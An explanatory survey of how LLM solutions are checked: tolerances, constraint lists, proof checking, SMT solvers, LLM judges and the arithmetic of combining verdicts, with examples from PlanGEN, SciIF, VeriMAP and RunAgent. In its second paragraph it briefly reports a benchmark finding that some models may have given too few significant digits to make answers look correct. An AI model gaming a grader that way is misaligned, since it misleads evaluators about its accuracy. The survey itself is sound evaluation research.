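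Significant figures describe how a solver writes a number, whereas a tolerance limits how far the number may be from the right value. PlanGEN's published solution gives a threshold of 3.291 × 10⁻⁷ eV, which has four significant figures, but the solver used ħ/2 instead of ħ, which would have given 6.582 × 10⁻⁷ eV. Rounding to four figures changes a number by at most 0.05%, far less than this factor of two.

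Checking the number of significant digits can still be worthwhile. *MaterialFigBENCH* (2026), a set of materials-science problems with diagrams, marks some answers wrong if their number of significant digits is inappropriate for the data. Some models gave too few digits, and the paper suggests they may have done so to make their answers look correct. A numerical tolerance alone would have accepted some of these answers.

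A tolerance can be absolute or relative. An absolute tolerance allows a fixed difference from the right value. In an example from *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests the analysis of biological data, a count of 1,374,915 cells can be off by 50. The benchmark sets such tolerances to allow for reasonable differences in method, such as the order in which a researcher filters the cells. A relative tolerance allows a percentage of the right value. It suits quantities that vary widely in size, but it allows no error when the right value is zero. The NuclearQAv2 grader allows 15% and divides by the stored answer. If that answer were zero, the division would fail and the grader would mark even a correct response wrong.

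*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) combines the two. If *v* is the model's value and *v*₀ the correct one, the answer passes when:

|*v* − *v*₀| ≤ max(*r*|*v*₀|, *a*)

Here *a* is a small absolute allowance for quantities that can be close to zero, and *r* is the relative tolerance, which is at least 1%. It rises when small changes in the inputs have a large effect on the answer:

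*r* = max(1%, 0.1% × κ)

The number κ is roughly the percentage change in the answer when the most influential input changes by 1%. For the threshold ħ/τ, a 1% change in the lifetime τ changes the answer by about 1%, so κ is 1 and the tolerance stays at 1%. If κ were 30, the tolerance would be 3%.

Nusrat derived tolerances by experiment. For each type and level of calculation, Nusrat took 300 problems, changed the decimal inputs at random by up to 0.05%, and recorded the largest change in each answer over 20 attempts. The tolerance had to cover the change in 99% of problems plus the rounding of the final answer. The resulting tolerances were 1% for most calculations and 0.5% for calibrating a radiation beam. This method takes more work than picking a round number, but it justifies the choice.

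Stating the accepted range also helps when a language model does the grading. In an earlier version of the SimpleQA factual test, the grader's instructions required a number to be correct to the last significant figure. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) replaced this rule with a range for each question. For the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the stored answer is 2,111,578 and the grader accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so an answer of 2,111,532, which is off by 46, now passes.

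These benchmarks all have a stored answer to compare with. A constraint agent's checker usually doesn't, but it can recalculate a step from the numbers in the solution. For example, PlanGEN's solution divides 6.582 × 10⁻¹⁶ by 2 and then by 10⁻⁹, and a program can confirm that the result is 3.291 × 10⁻⁷. This tests the arithmetic, but not whether the solver should have divided by 2.

A tolerance also hides any mistake that changes the answer by less than the tolerance. Nusrat listed 97 mistakes that a physicist could plausibly make, such as omitting a correction, and calculated the wrong answers they would produce. When a mistake typically changed the answer by at least twice the tolerance, the grader rejected the result in 71% to 100% of trials. When the typical change was smaller than the tolerance, the grader rejected the result in at most 48% of trials. In the hardest beam-calibration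 problems, it never caught the omission of two small corrections, although the official protocol requires them. One of GPT-6 Luna's answers also passed because two errors in its calculation largely cancelled out.

### The wrong lifetime and the right option

The constraint list for the quantum question has a more serious problem than vague wording. To get a single time for the calculation, it averages the two lifetimes, which gives 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ seconds. PlanGEN's published solution ignores this and uses the shorter lifetime, 10⁻⁹ seconds. The list also suggests three different limits, and the two lifetimes together with the three limits give six possible thresholds:

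| Limit on the energy gap | With the average lifetime | With the shorter lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| ħ/(2Δ*t*) | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ eV | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ eV |
| ħ/Δ*t* | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ eV | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ eV |
| 2ħ/Δ*t* | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ eV | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ eV |

The shorter lifetime is the better choice because the shorter-lived state has the wider spread of energies, and the gap has to exceed that spread. Averaging the lifetimes gives a misleading threshold when one state lasts much longer than the other. If the second lifetime were 10⁻⁶ seconds, the first level would still be about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ eV wide, but using the average lifetime would lower ħ/Δ*t* to 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ eV. Option B, at 10⁻⁸ eV, would then pass, even though the gap would be far smaller than the first level's width.

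None of this affects the answer to the actual question, because option D passes all six thresholds and the other three options fail all six. But an option of 2 × 10⁻⁷ eV would pass with the average lifetime and the limit ħ/Δ*t*, and fail with the shorter lifetime. A checker that followed the list would wrongly accept it as clearly resolvable. Choosing one lifetime and one limit would make the list testable, for example "the gap must be at least ten times ħ divided by the shorter lifetime", which comes to 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ eV. The factor of ten is a judgement about what "clearly" means, and the agent should label it as one.

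Widely spaced options can hide wrong calculations in other subjects too. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, gave models the same atmospheric-science problems with and without the options. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right option 94.5% of the time, but when it had to calculate the answer with code, it came within 5% of the stored value only 60.0% of the time. Allowing a 20% error raised this only to 61.9%, so most of the wrong answers were off by more than 20%. After the researchers removed faulty stored answers and corrected for guessing, the gap between the two scores was still 12 to 27 points across the models. In many cases, a model calculated a badly wrong value and then picked the nearest option.

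### A right answer with a faulty proof

Parmar and colleagues' third published constraint list is for a competition problem about prime numbers. A sequence starts with a positive integer *x*₁ = *a*, and each later term is double the previous one plus 1, so *x*₂ = 2*a* + 1 and *x*₃ = 4*a* + 3. A second sequence is defined by *y*ₙ = 2^(*x*ₙ) − 1. The task is to find the largest *k* such that *y*₁ to *y*ₖ are all prime for some choice of *a*. The answer is 2.

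The constraint agent produced 14 constraints, which bear on different things:

| What they bear on | Constraints |
|---|---|
| The answer | Use the two formulas as given; deal with *k* = 1; write any code correctly |
| The proof | Know that *y*ₙ can be prime only if *x*ₙ is; justify each step; have a strategy for finding the largest *k*; argue that no larger *k* is possible; justify the primality test; justify the range of *a* searched; say when the search stops |
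| Presentation and practicalities | Be clear and concise; be well organised; give enough detail to reproduce the result; consider computing resources |

A solution could satisfy everything in the first row and still give the wrong answer. According to the item on *k* = 1, a prime *a* makes *y*₁ a "potential" prime, which confirms that *k* is at least 1. This is a bad argument, because *y*₁ may be composite. For *a* = 11, *y*₁ is 2,047, which is 23 × 89. The items about searching also fit the problem poorly, because a search can never cover every positive integer and a good proof may not need one. A strict checker could reject a proof that uses no search for not stating when the search stops.

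The most important constraint, that no larger *k* is possible, asks for an argument "or at least a strategy for developing an argument". A solver could meet this by promising a proof by contradiction. Two testable conditions would replace it:

1. The solution gives a value of *a* for which *y*₁ and *y*₂ are both prime.
2. It shows that for every *a*, at least one of *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ is not prime.

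The published solution meets the first with *a* = 2, which gives *y*₁ = 3 and *y*₂ = 31. For the second, it uses the remainder when *a* is divided by 3. If *a* is a multiple of 3, then so is *x*₃, which rules out a prime *y*₃. Since *a* has to be prime, this case contains only *a* = 3. If the remainder is 1, *x*₂ is a multiple of 3, which rules out a prime *y*₂. The argument leaves open the difficult case, a remainder of 2. For *a* = 5, the values of *x* are 5, 11 and 23, all of which are prime, so the argument does not exclude *a* = 5.

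A correct proof is not much longer. If 2^*m* − 1 is prime, then *m* is prime, so *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ must all be prime. There are two cases:

- If *a* = 2, then *x*₃ = 11 and *y*₃ = 2,047 = 23 × 89, which is not prime.
- If *a* is an odd prime, then *x*₃ = 4*a* + 3 leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 8. By a standard theorem, a prime *q* with that remainder divides 2^((*q* − 1)/2) − 1. Taking *q* = *x*₃ makes (*q* − 1)/2 equal to *x*₂, so *x*₃ divides *y*₂. Since *y*₂ is larger than *x*₃, it is not prime.

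Therefore, no *a* makes all three prime, and *k* = 2. For *a* = 5, the proof implies that 23 divides *y*₂ = 2,047, which it does.

To test the second condition, a checker needs the full written argument, with its cases set out. It can then try values of *a* and check which case covers each one. Trying *a* = 5 exposes the gap in the published argument. This test won't catch a false step inside a case. For example, a solver might also apply the theorem to *a* = 2, although *x*₃ = 11 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 8. Every value of *a* would then have a case, but the proof would falsely imply that 11 divides 31.

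*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) suggests a further condition that would help with such steps. Every claim the proof depends on should follow from the stated premises, come from a verified source, or be labeled unverified. The paper audited eight failed proofs and traced every failure to unjustified premises that the model had slipped into the argument.

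Models often do better on final answers than on proofs. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) contains research-level problems that need a full proof, each with follow-up questions that have a final answer. GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the final answers but solved only about 49% of the main problems completely. The follow-up questions are often easier than the main problem, so the gap doesn't measure how often a right answer comes with a bad proof. Judging proofs is also hard for people. When more than one mathematician graded the same solution from 0 to 3, they gave the same mark 56.2% of the time.

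### Scoring the written evidence

Two benchmarks from 2026 score answers against requirements like these by combining rule-based checks with language-model judges. *SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 334 university-level science problems with requirements from a fixed list of ten, which covers units, assumptions and numerical methods, among others. The prompt specifies the evidence that the answer must contain. A program first checks whatever it can, including numerical values, unit declarations and the form of mathematical expressions. Where the program can't decide reliably, two language-model judges must both agree that the evidence is there. The judges may not fill in steps missing from the answer.

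SciIF scores the answer and the evidence separately. Strong models got more than 80% of the answers right, but no model met every requirement on more than 29.6% of the problems. Some requirements were much harder than others:

| Requirement | Evidence needed | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary conditions | A check that the solution meets the limits in the problem | 74.8% | 52.9% |
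| Assumptions | A key assumption, its effect and the step that uses it | 65.3% | 52.5% |
| Symbols and constants | Definitions, units and a constant meaning throughout | 41.2% | 47.1% |
| Units | Units at first use, consistency and a short unit check | 38.3% | 20.8% |
| Range of validity | Where the method applies and how it fails elsewhere | 32.7% | 23.5% |

An answer with correct units throughout still fails on units if it lacks a written unit check, so GPT-5.2's low score for units does not mean that it gets them wrong in most problems. Whether a missing check should count as a failure depends on the user. An engineer who has to sign off a calculation may want the check in writing, but someone who only needs the number would consider it optional.

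Scores fall quickly as the number of requirements grows. GPT-5.2 met every requirement in 55.2% of problems with two requirements and 5.9% of problems with five. If it met each requirement independently at the rate implied by the two-requirement score, it would pass about 23% of the five-requirement problems. Su and colleagues attribute the drop to difficulty in keeping track of several requirements at once. However, few problems had five requirements, and those problems may have included harder requirements.

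SciIF also provides direct evidence that precise wording matters. Before the judges' instructions spelled out the thresholds, GPT-5.1 passed 68.7% of the cases in one comparison and Gemini 3 Flash, the other judge, passed 88.0%. They disagreed partly about how much numerical error to allow, with thresholds as far apart as 0.1 and 0.01. After the change, they passed 79.1% and 81.4%, which cut the gap from 19.3 points to 2.3. The judges now apply nearly the same standard, although their agreement doesn't show that the standard is right.

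*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to 57,750 engineering questions. Its software checks for a missing final answer, extracts numbers, checks units, and tests explicit limits when it can turn them into simple conditions. A judge uses a rubric to check the other limits, whether the answer states its assumptions, and whether it avoids adding premises that change the problem.

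The published results are average scores from three language-model judges, which compared each answer with a reference answer and rated it from 1 to 5. GPT-5 scored highest of the seven models with 4.48, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 with 4.30. Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest with 2.96. The judges ranked the models consistently but differed in strictness, with one scoring 0.41 points below the overall average and another 0.29 above it.

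A single average is less useful than SciIF's separate verdicts for diagnosing errors. A score of 4 could mean a sound calculation with a missing unit, or a complete answer with a weak explanation. The ERI scores also depend on reference answers that a language model wrote. Naser and colleagues looked for faulty references by finding questions on which the strongest models scored 3 or less, and only 1.7% of questions did. They treat that figure as an upper limit on faulty references. This holds only if the strongest models did not share the references' mistakes, because a model that repeats a reference's mistake gets a high score.

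## Checking a solution and combining the verdicts

A testable constraint still needs a checker that applies it correctly. The checker can be a constraint solver, a language-model judge or a program that a language model writes, and each can introduce errors.

| Checker | What it can test | Guarantee if the constraint is right | Mistakes it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated program | Anything it can compute from a given solution, such as times, sums and formats | The same verdict every time, and the right one if the code matches the constraint | Code that tests something else; values misread from the solution |
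| Constraint solver | Whether a solution meets formal constraints, and whether any solution could | A solution that meets them all or a proof that none exists, if the solver finishes | Formulas that don't match the constraint; constraints it can't handle |
| Language-model judge | Matters of meaning, such as whether a proof justifies a step | None | Misreadings, wrong arithmetic, verdicts that contradict their own reasoning |

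For example, the meeting for Michelle, Steven and Jerry must avoid Jerry's block from 10:00 to 11:00. A program checks this constraint by testing whether the end time *e* ≤ 10:00 or the start time *s* ≥ 11:00. It always rejects a meeting from 9:30 to 10:30, because both comparisons are false. But the program first has to extract the start and end times from the text of the plan, and if it gets them wrong, the comparisons are useless.

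A solver can run the same test. It can also treat *s* and *e* as unknowns and look for values that meet all fourteen constraints, which gives 14:30 to 15:30. Adding the constraint *s* ≠ 14:30 then lets the solver prove that no other time works. A program could show the same thing by trying every minute of the working day. That approach fails when there are infinitely many candidates, as in the prime-number problem, and a solver may fail there too.

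A judge can check a constraint that hasn't been translated into code, so it is the practical choice for constraints such as "the argument covers every case". However, its verdict may be wrong even when the constraint is right and the solution is clear.

### Turning constraints into code

Chen, Babikian and colleagues measured how often models get the translation right. In Chen, Babikian and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation*, four models converted plain-English requirements for strings of text, such as email addresses and dates, into two kinds of check. One kind was a Python function. The other was a formula for an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical statements about numbers, strings and other data can all be true. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories".)

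The two kinds of check can express the same requirement very differently. For the requirement that an email address contain exactly one "@", the Python function counts the "@" characters and compares the total with 1. The solver formula requires the string to contain an "@" and not to match a pattern with two of them.

The researchers tested each check on ten strings, five that met the requirement and five that broke it, and counted it as correct only if it classified all ten correctly. When the models translated one requirement at a time, all the Python checks from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 were correct, as were 98% of those from the small model Llama 3.1 8B. For solver formulas, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 got just over 75% right, and Llama 3.1 8B got less than 20%. Many of the faulty formulas were not valid input for a solver, which makes them easy to detect.

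Ten strings can't expose every mistake, so these scores are upper estimates. For the formulas, the researchers could also use a solver to try to prove that a generated version was equivalent to a hand-written one, and the results were close to those from the ten strings. They had no such method for Python. The requirements came from common programming exercises, which models have probably seen in training, so constraints from unfamiliar problems may be harder to translate.

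The experiment gives some support for atomic constraints. All four models wrote better solver formulas when they received requirements separately rather than together. The gain was more than 10% for GPT-4o-mini and about 3% for GPT-4o.

Despite their lower scores, solver formulas can show that a problem has no solution, which the Python checks can't. Suppose an email address must contain exactly one "@", end with a full stop and have no full stop after the "@". No address can meet all three requirements, because a full stop at the end has to come after the "@". A solver can prove this, whereas a Python check can only reject individual addresses.

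A solver can fail to reach an answer even when the formulas are right. The researchers ran CVC5, an SMT solver, on hand-written formulas for 340 sets of requirements, with a limit of five seconds each. It failed to decide 56 of them, 53 of which turned out to have a solution. Palindromes are one source of difficulty. A Python program can reverse a string and compare, but a solver has to handle every pair of matching positions in a string that is still unknown.

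Chen and colleagues therefore used Python to test any string a model proposed, and a solver to test any claim that no string could meet the requirements. With generated checks, the best pairings of models produced valid strings at more than 95% of the rate they achieved with hand-written checks. For spotting impossible requirements, the best pairing reached only about 88% of the score with hand-written checks, probably because of the weaker solver formulas.

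The most troublesome failure occurs when the solution and the check are wrong in the same way. For example, a problem might require an email address with a full stop after the "@". A model that overlooks the words "after the @" could propose "a.b@com" and write a check that accepts any address containing a full stop. The address would pass the check, and nothing in the result would reveal the mistake.

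### Planning with a solver

A solver can also write the plan. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model breaks a travel request into steps for setting up the constraints. The model then turns each step into code that looks up flights and other details and passes the constraints to Z3, another SMT solver. Three hand-written examples show the model how to do this. Any plan Z3 finds meets every constraint in the code.

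This method produced fully correct plans for 93.9% of the 1,000 test requests in TravelPlanner with Claude 3 Opus and 90.2% with GPT-4. On the 180 validation requests, it did so for 93.3% with both models. The reasoning model o1-preview, which received all the travel information and wrote the plans itself, produced fully correct plans for 10.0% of the validation requests.

The researchers describe the method as guaranteed to find a plan if one exists. The guarantee covers only the constraints in the code, and only if the solver has enough time. Z3 usually took less than a minute but exceeded a 30-minute limit on 1.3% of the requests. For Mistral Large, a weaker model, the code was a bigger problem than the time limit, and it solved only 67.8% of the test requests. Even so, 97.0% of the plans it delivered were correct. Most of its failures left the user without a plan, which is much easier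 to notice than a mistake in a plan.

When no plan exists, a solver can name a set of constraints that conflict, called an unsatisfiable core. This could have exposed the merged block in PlanGEN's calendar list. In the half-hour version where Michelle asks not to meet before 15:30, the solver would report a conflict between four constraints:

- The meeting lasts 30 minutes.
- It starts at 15:30 or later.
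- It ends by 17:00.
- It avoids Jerry's block from 15:30 to 17:00.

Anyone who compared these four with the problem would find that Jerry has no such block.

Hao and colleagues used conflicts of this kind to suggest changes to impossible requests, such as a higher budget or a different destination. Simulated users accepted or refused the suggestions. Within 20 rounds, the system found a workable plan for an average of 81.6% of 39 international requests and 91.7% of 12 requests adapted from TravelPlanner. A version without the solver succeeded on about 25% of each set, but it had only one round, so the comparison exaggerates the solver's contribution.

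### PlanGEN's single score

PlanGEN's verification agent is a language-model judge that considers all the constraints in one call and gives the plan a whole-number score from −100 to 100. The prompt requires "strict evaluation standards" and a score that reflects progress towards the correct solution. It doesn't define a score of 0 or specify how many points to deduct for a broken constraint.

How the score is used depends on the search method. The version with a selection agent accepts a plan as final if it reaches a pass mark, such as 95, and otherwise sends it back for revision. The best-of-N version generates five plans and keeps the one with the highest score, even if that score is below the pass mark.

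In about 1,100 samples from the science and finance benchmarks, Parmar and colleagues found that a correct answer was more likely when the score was higher. Successful attempts mostly scored between 80 and 100, and failures between 20 and 40, but a small group of failures scored between 80 and 90. A pass mark of 95 would reject these, but best-of-N would select one if the other four plans scored lower.

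In the published calendar verdict, the judge wrongly treats 9:30 to 10:30 as a viable slot and the plan's final answer as missing. It also credits the plan with the 9:30 slot, but the plan lists Jerry as free only from 9:30 to 10:00 and gives a different slot as the only one that suits everyone.

The judge describes the supposedly missing answer as "the prioritized earliest time slot" and a key part of the task, but the problem requires only a time that works.

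These claims are also inconsistent with one another. If 9:30 to 10:30 were viable and the task called for the earliest slot, 14:30 would be the wrong answer. If the plan had no final answer, it shouldn't pass. The judge nevertheless awards 95, exactly the example pass mark. A score of 94 would have sent a correct plan back for revision, even though it already included a final answer.

One published example can't show how often this happens, but it does illustrate the advantage of judging each constraint separately. The proposed meeting meets all fourteen constraints, and none of them gives the judge a reason to discuss another slot or mark the plan down for its presentation.

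### From GPT-4 to newer judges

Much of the early evidence against language-model judges comes from tests of GPT-4. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested it on 100 problems of each of four kinds. In Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, the solver colours a network of points so that no two linked points have the same colour. In Blocksworld, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised.

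GPT-4 proposed a solution and then judged it in a separate call. If it rejected the solution, it tried again with its own criticism in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers compared this with a sound checker, meaning conventional software that applied the rules correctly. In one version, the software pointed out the first error in each failed attempt. In another, the software gave no feedback, and GPT-4 received the original question again.

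| Problem | GPT-4's first answer | GPT-4 as judge | Software, first error reported | Software, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

GPT-4 made its own results worse on three of the four tasks, mainly because it rejected so many correct solutions. In a separate test of its judgement, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. Its accuracy in judging Mystery Blocksworld plans was 79.6%, barely above the 79.4% it would have scored by rejecting every plan. For graph colouring, its accuracy was 72.4%, below the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting everything.

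The last column of the table suggests that detailed feedback was often unnecessary. Much of the improvement came from letting GPT-4 guess repeatedly and using reliable software to identify a correct answer. In Blocksworld, however, reporting the first error raised the score from 68% to 87%.

These results support using a sound checker when one is available. They don't show that a constraint agent can produce one, because people had already written the rules. The error rates were also measured on GPT-4, and later models have done much better at finding faults in plans.

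In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues had newer models review sequences of actions that people had carried out in simulated household tasks. The models judged whether actions were unnecessary, contradictory or missing. In a single pass, o4-mini found 80% of the errors that human annotators had marked, and 93% of the errors it flagged were real. DeepSeek-R1 found 68% with no false positives, and a simple rule-based checker found only 22%. When a second model revised the plans and the judge reviewed them again, Gemini 2.5 as the judge found up to 89% of the errors, and 99% of those it flagged were real.

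These figures are for individual actions, whereas Stechly and colleagues counted whole solutions, and the two rates can differ widely. If a plan contains three errors and a judge has an independent 80% chance of finding each, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one, which is enough to reject the plan, but only a 51% chance of finding all three, which is necessary to repair it. The figures also don't measure how often a judge objects to a plan with no errors. And some of the actions counted as errors were only inefficient, such as picking up an object the task didn't need. These wouldn't break a constraint unless the problem asked for the shortest plan.

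### RunAgent's two calls

A judge can reason correctly and still give the wrong verdict. When Stechly and colleagues showed GPT-4 correct Game of 24 expressions, it calculated the value as 24 for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%. Srivastava and colleagues found similar contradictions when a judgement was made in a single call, so RunAgent uses two calls for each relevant constraint.

The first call receives the constraint, the latest step and its output, a short summary of the earlier steps and any facts the user supplied. It writes a paragraph explaining whether the output violates the constraint. The second call receives only the constraint and that paragraph, and answers "Yes" or "No".

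Neither call receives the full problem. Srivastava and colleagues left it out because a model that sees the problem may start solving it instead of checking the constraint. The earlier calls, which decide whether a step needs checking and which constraints are relevant, do see the problem. The summary contains only results from steps that RunAgent has accepted, with no suggestions about what to do next. The researchers tested RunAgent with and without constraint checking as a whole, so they did not measure how much the second call or hiding the problem helps.

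Because the judge doesn't see the problem, each constraint has to contain the details needed to test it. For example, the judge can't apply "the meeting must suit Jerry" without Jerry's calendar. The judge also can't detect that a constraint is wrong. Given Jerry's merged block, it would reason soundly from the constraint but reject a valid half-hour meeting at 16:00.

The second call can correct a verdict that doesn't match the first call's reasoning, but it is unlikely to correct the reasoning itself. If the first call wrongly states that a meeting from 9:30 to 10:30 ends before Jerry's 10:00 block, the second will probably report no violation. In the published prompt, "Yes" means that the output violates the constraint, but the published pseudocode treats "No" as a violation, so a program that used both unchanged would reverse every verdict.

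This approach also uses many calls. If all fourteen calendar constraints are relevant to a step, RunAgent may need 43 calls to check it: one to decide whether the step needs checking, 14 to select the constraints and 28 to judge them. A program could do the same work with at most 25 comparisons. If a step keeps failing, RunAgent eventually accepts a new answer from a language model without checking it, so the finished plan may still violate a constraint that RunAgent identified.

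### VeriMAP's mixed checks

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, which uses both programs and language-model judges to check results. A planning model divides a task into subtasks and writes the checks for each one before the work begins. In the main tests, GPT-4.1 was the planner and a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, carried out the subtasks. GPT-4o-mini had to return its results as named values in a fixed format so that Python code could check them without parsing prose.

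The planner writes Python checks for formats, calculations and other properties that code can test. It writes plain-English instructions for a judge to check matters of meaning, such as whether a summary mentions a particular topic. The judge can use tools and must answer 0 or 1. The mix of checks depends on the task. VeriMAP ran an average of 14.15 Python checks and 2.41 plain-English checks per task on difficult programming problems, and 0.25 and 7.36 on questions about news articles.

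Every check must pass. If one fails, the model that did the subtask receives the program's error message or the judge's explanation and tries again. After repeated failures, the planner writes a new plan.

One of the paper's examples shows why a program can be useful even in a mathematical argument. The problem asks whether some real number *x* is never a solution of this equation, whatever the value of *a*:

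(1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0

Collecting the terms that contain *a* gives:

*a*(*x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4) + (*x*⁴ + *x*³ − 2*x*²) = 0

The first bracket is zero when *x* is 2 or −2, so *a* disappears from the equation. The model solving the problem concluded that both numbers were answers. But at *x* = −2 the second bracket is also zero, so the equation holds for every *a*. Only *x* = 2 is correct, since it leaves the impossible statement 16 = 0. A general-purpose judge accepted both answers, but a Python check that VeriMAP's planner had written using the original equation caught the mistake.

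Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP's checks with a judge that simply asked whether the output followed the subtask's instructions:

| Benchmark | VeriMAP false acceptances | VeriMAP false rejections | General judge false acceptances | General judge false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (news questions) | 21.24% | 4.81% | 18.80% | 14.20% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 2.14% | 18.57% | 13.51% | 0.68% |
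| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 22.97% | 21.62% | 71.62% | 0.00% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.40% | 0.40% | 12.80% | 1.80% |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 55.40% | 1.00% | 65.40% | 1.40% |

These appear to be percentages of all tasks. On BigCodeBench-Hard, for example, the system with the general judge solved 28.38% of tasks and its false acceptances account for the other 71.62%, so the judge seems to have accepted every wrong program. VeriMAP's checks caught many more wrong programs but were too strict. VeriMAP solved 40.54% of these tasks, so its false rejections, at 21.62%, would be about half of its correct programs.

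On Olympiads, VeriMAP solved 41.2% of the problems, so about 94% of its wrong answers had passed every check. That share is high partly because VeriMAP keeps trying until its checks pass. It replaces many of the wrong answers that fail, so most of those left are ones its checks can't detect.

### Combining the verdicts

VeriMAP's rule that every check must pass is called strict conjunction, and it matches the definition of a constraint set. Other rules can give a different result even when every individual verdict is right. The impossible meeting from 9:30 to 10:30 meets thirteen of the fourteen calendar constraints:

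| Rule | Verdict on the 9:30 meeting | Where the rule is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Strict conjunction | Rejected | Hard requirements |
| Equal weights with a 90% pass mark | Accepted with 93% | Preferences |
| Majority of the constraints | Accepted by 13 to 1 | Repeated verdicts on one constraint |
| One overall score | Depends on the judge | Ranking several candidates |

Weighting lets a solution make up for failing one check by passing others. This is reasonable for preferences, since a traveller may accept a worse hotel in exchange for a better flight. But if Jerry is unavailable at 10:00, a schedule that needs him then fails regardless of its other merits. Xu and colleagues suggest weighting checks by importance as future work. It would be safer to reject any solution that fails a hard requirement first, and use weights only to rank the rest. An overall score can also rank solutions, but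 it doesn't identify which requirement a rejected solution failed.

The drawback of strict conjunction is that false rejections accumulate. Suppose that each of *n* checks wrongly rejects a share *p* of correct solutions, and that the checks err independently. The share of correct solutions that fail at least one check is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If ten checks each wrongly reject 3% of correct solutions, and their errors are independent, about 26% of correct solutions (1 − 0.97¹⁰) will fail at least one check. With fourteen checks, the combined rate is about 35%. To keep the combined rate for ten checks down to 3%, each could wrongly reject only about 0.3%. If the errors aren't independent, ten checks with 3% error rates could have a combined rate anywhere from 3%, when they all reject the same correct solutions, to 30%, when no two reject the same one.

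A check helps catch a wrong solution only if it covers a requirement that the solution breaks. If a plan breaks one constraint and the relevant check misses 10% of violations, the plan has up to a 10% chance of passing, however many other checks there are. If it breaks two constraints and the check for each one misses 10% of violations, the chance falls to 1%, again assuming the checks' errors are independent.

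Majority voting can make an individual verdict more reliable. If three judges consider the same constraint and each errs 10% of the time, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The error rate therefore falls from 10% to 2.8% if the judges err independently. Under the same assumptions, SciIF's rule that two judges must both find the evidence would reduce false acceptances from 10% to 1% but raise false rejections from 10% to 19%.

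Voting on each constraint and then requiring every constraint to pass combines the advantages of both rules. With three independent judges per constraint, a 3% false-rejection rate falls to about 0.26%. Across ten constraints, the combined rate is 2.6%, compared with 26% without voting. Voting takes three times as many judgements, so it makes sense to check constraints with programs wherever possible and vote only on those that need a judge.

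Three calls to the same model are probably not independent, because they may misread the same sentence in the same way. If each judge still errs 10% of the time, but half of those errors are shared by all three, the majority would be wrong about 5.8% of the time, twice the figure for independent judges. Running the same program three times would not help, because a bug produces the same wrong verdict each time. Using different models or different kinds of checker should make shared errors less common, but if they all work from PlanGEN's calendar list, they will all still wrongly conclude that Jerry is busy at 16:00.

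## How much constraint checking improves accuracy

A system can use the verdict from a constraint check to choose among several candidates, as PlanGEN's best-of-N version does, or to send a failed solution back for repair, as RunAgent does. Both give the solver extra attempts, which can raise accuracy even when the constraints contribute nothing, as GPT-4's repeated guesses did in tests by Stechly and colleagues.

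A controlled test of the constraints would keep the solver, the judge and the number of attempts the same and change only whether the judge receives the constraints. Most published trials change several of these at once.

### What imperfect checks can achieve

If a solver gets a problem right with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *N* candidates is correct is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is 40% and there are five candidates, this chance is 92%, so a perfect checker would select a correct candidate 92% of the time.

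A real checker falsely rejects a share *r* of correct candidates and falsely accepts a share *f* of wrong ones. A candidate that passes is then correct with probability:

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

With *r* at 10% and *f* at 20%, this is 75%. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that one passes, but does not raise the 75%.

One round of repair changes accuracy by:

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*h* − *prb*

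Here *h* is the share of rejected wrong solutions that the solver fixes, and *b* is the share of rejected correct solutions that it spoils. If *h* is 50% and *b* is 40%, a solver that starts at 40% accuracy gains about 22 points. A solver that starts at 95% loses about 2 points with the same checker, because it has few wrong solutions to fix and many correct ones to spoil.

### Separating the constraints from the extra attempts

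PlanGEN's results date from early 2025, and most of them come from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Parmar and colleagues also ran some of the tests with two other models:

| Task | Model | One call | Best of five | With the selection agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.90% | 60.70% | 59.30% |
| Calendar | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.10% | 68.90% | 66.55% |
| Competition mathematics | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32.63% | 53.85% | 55.94% |
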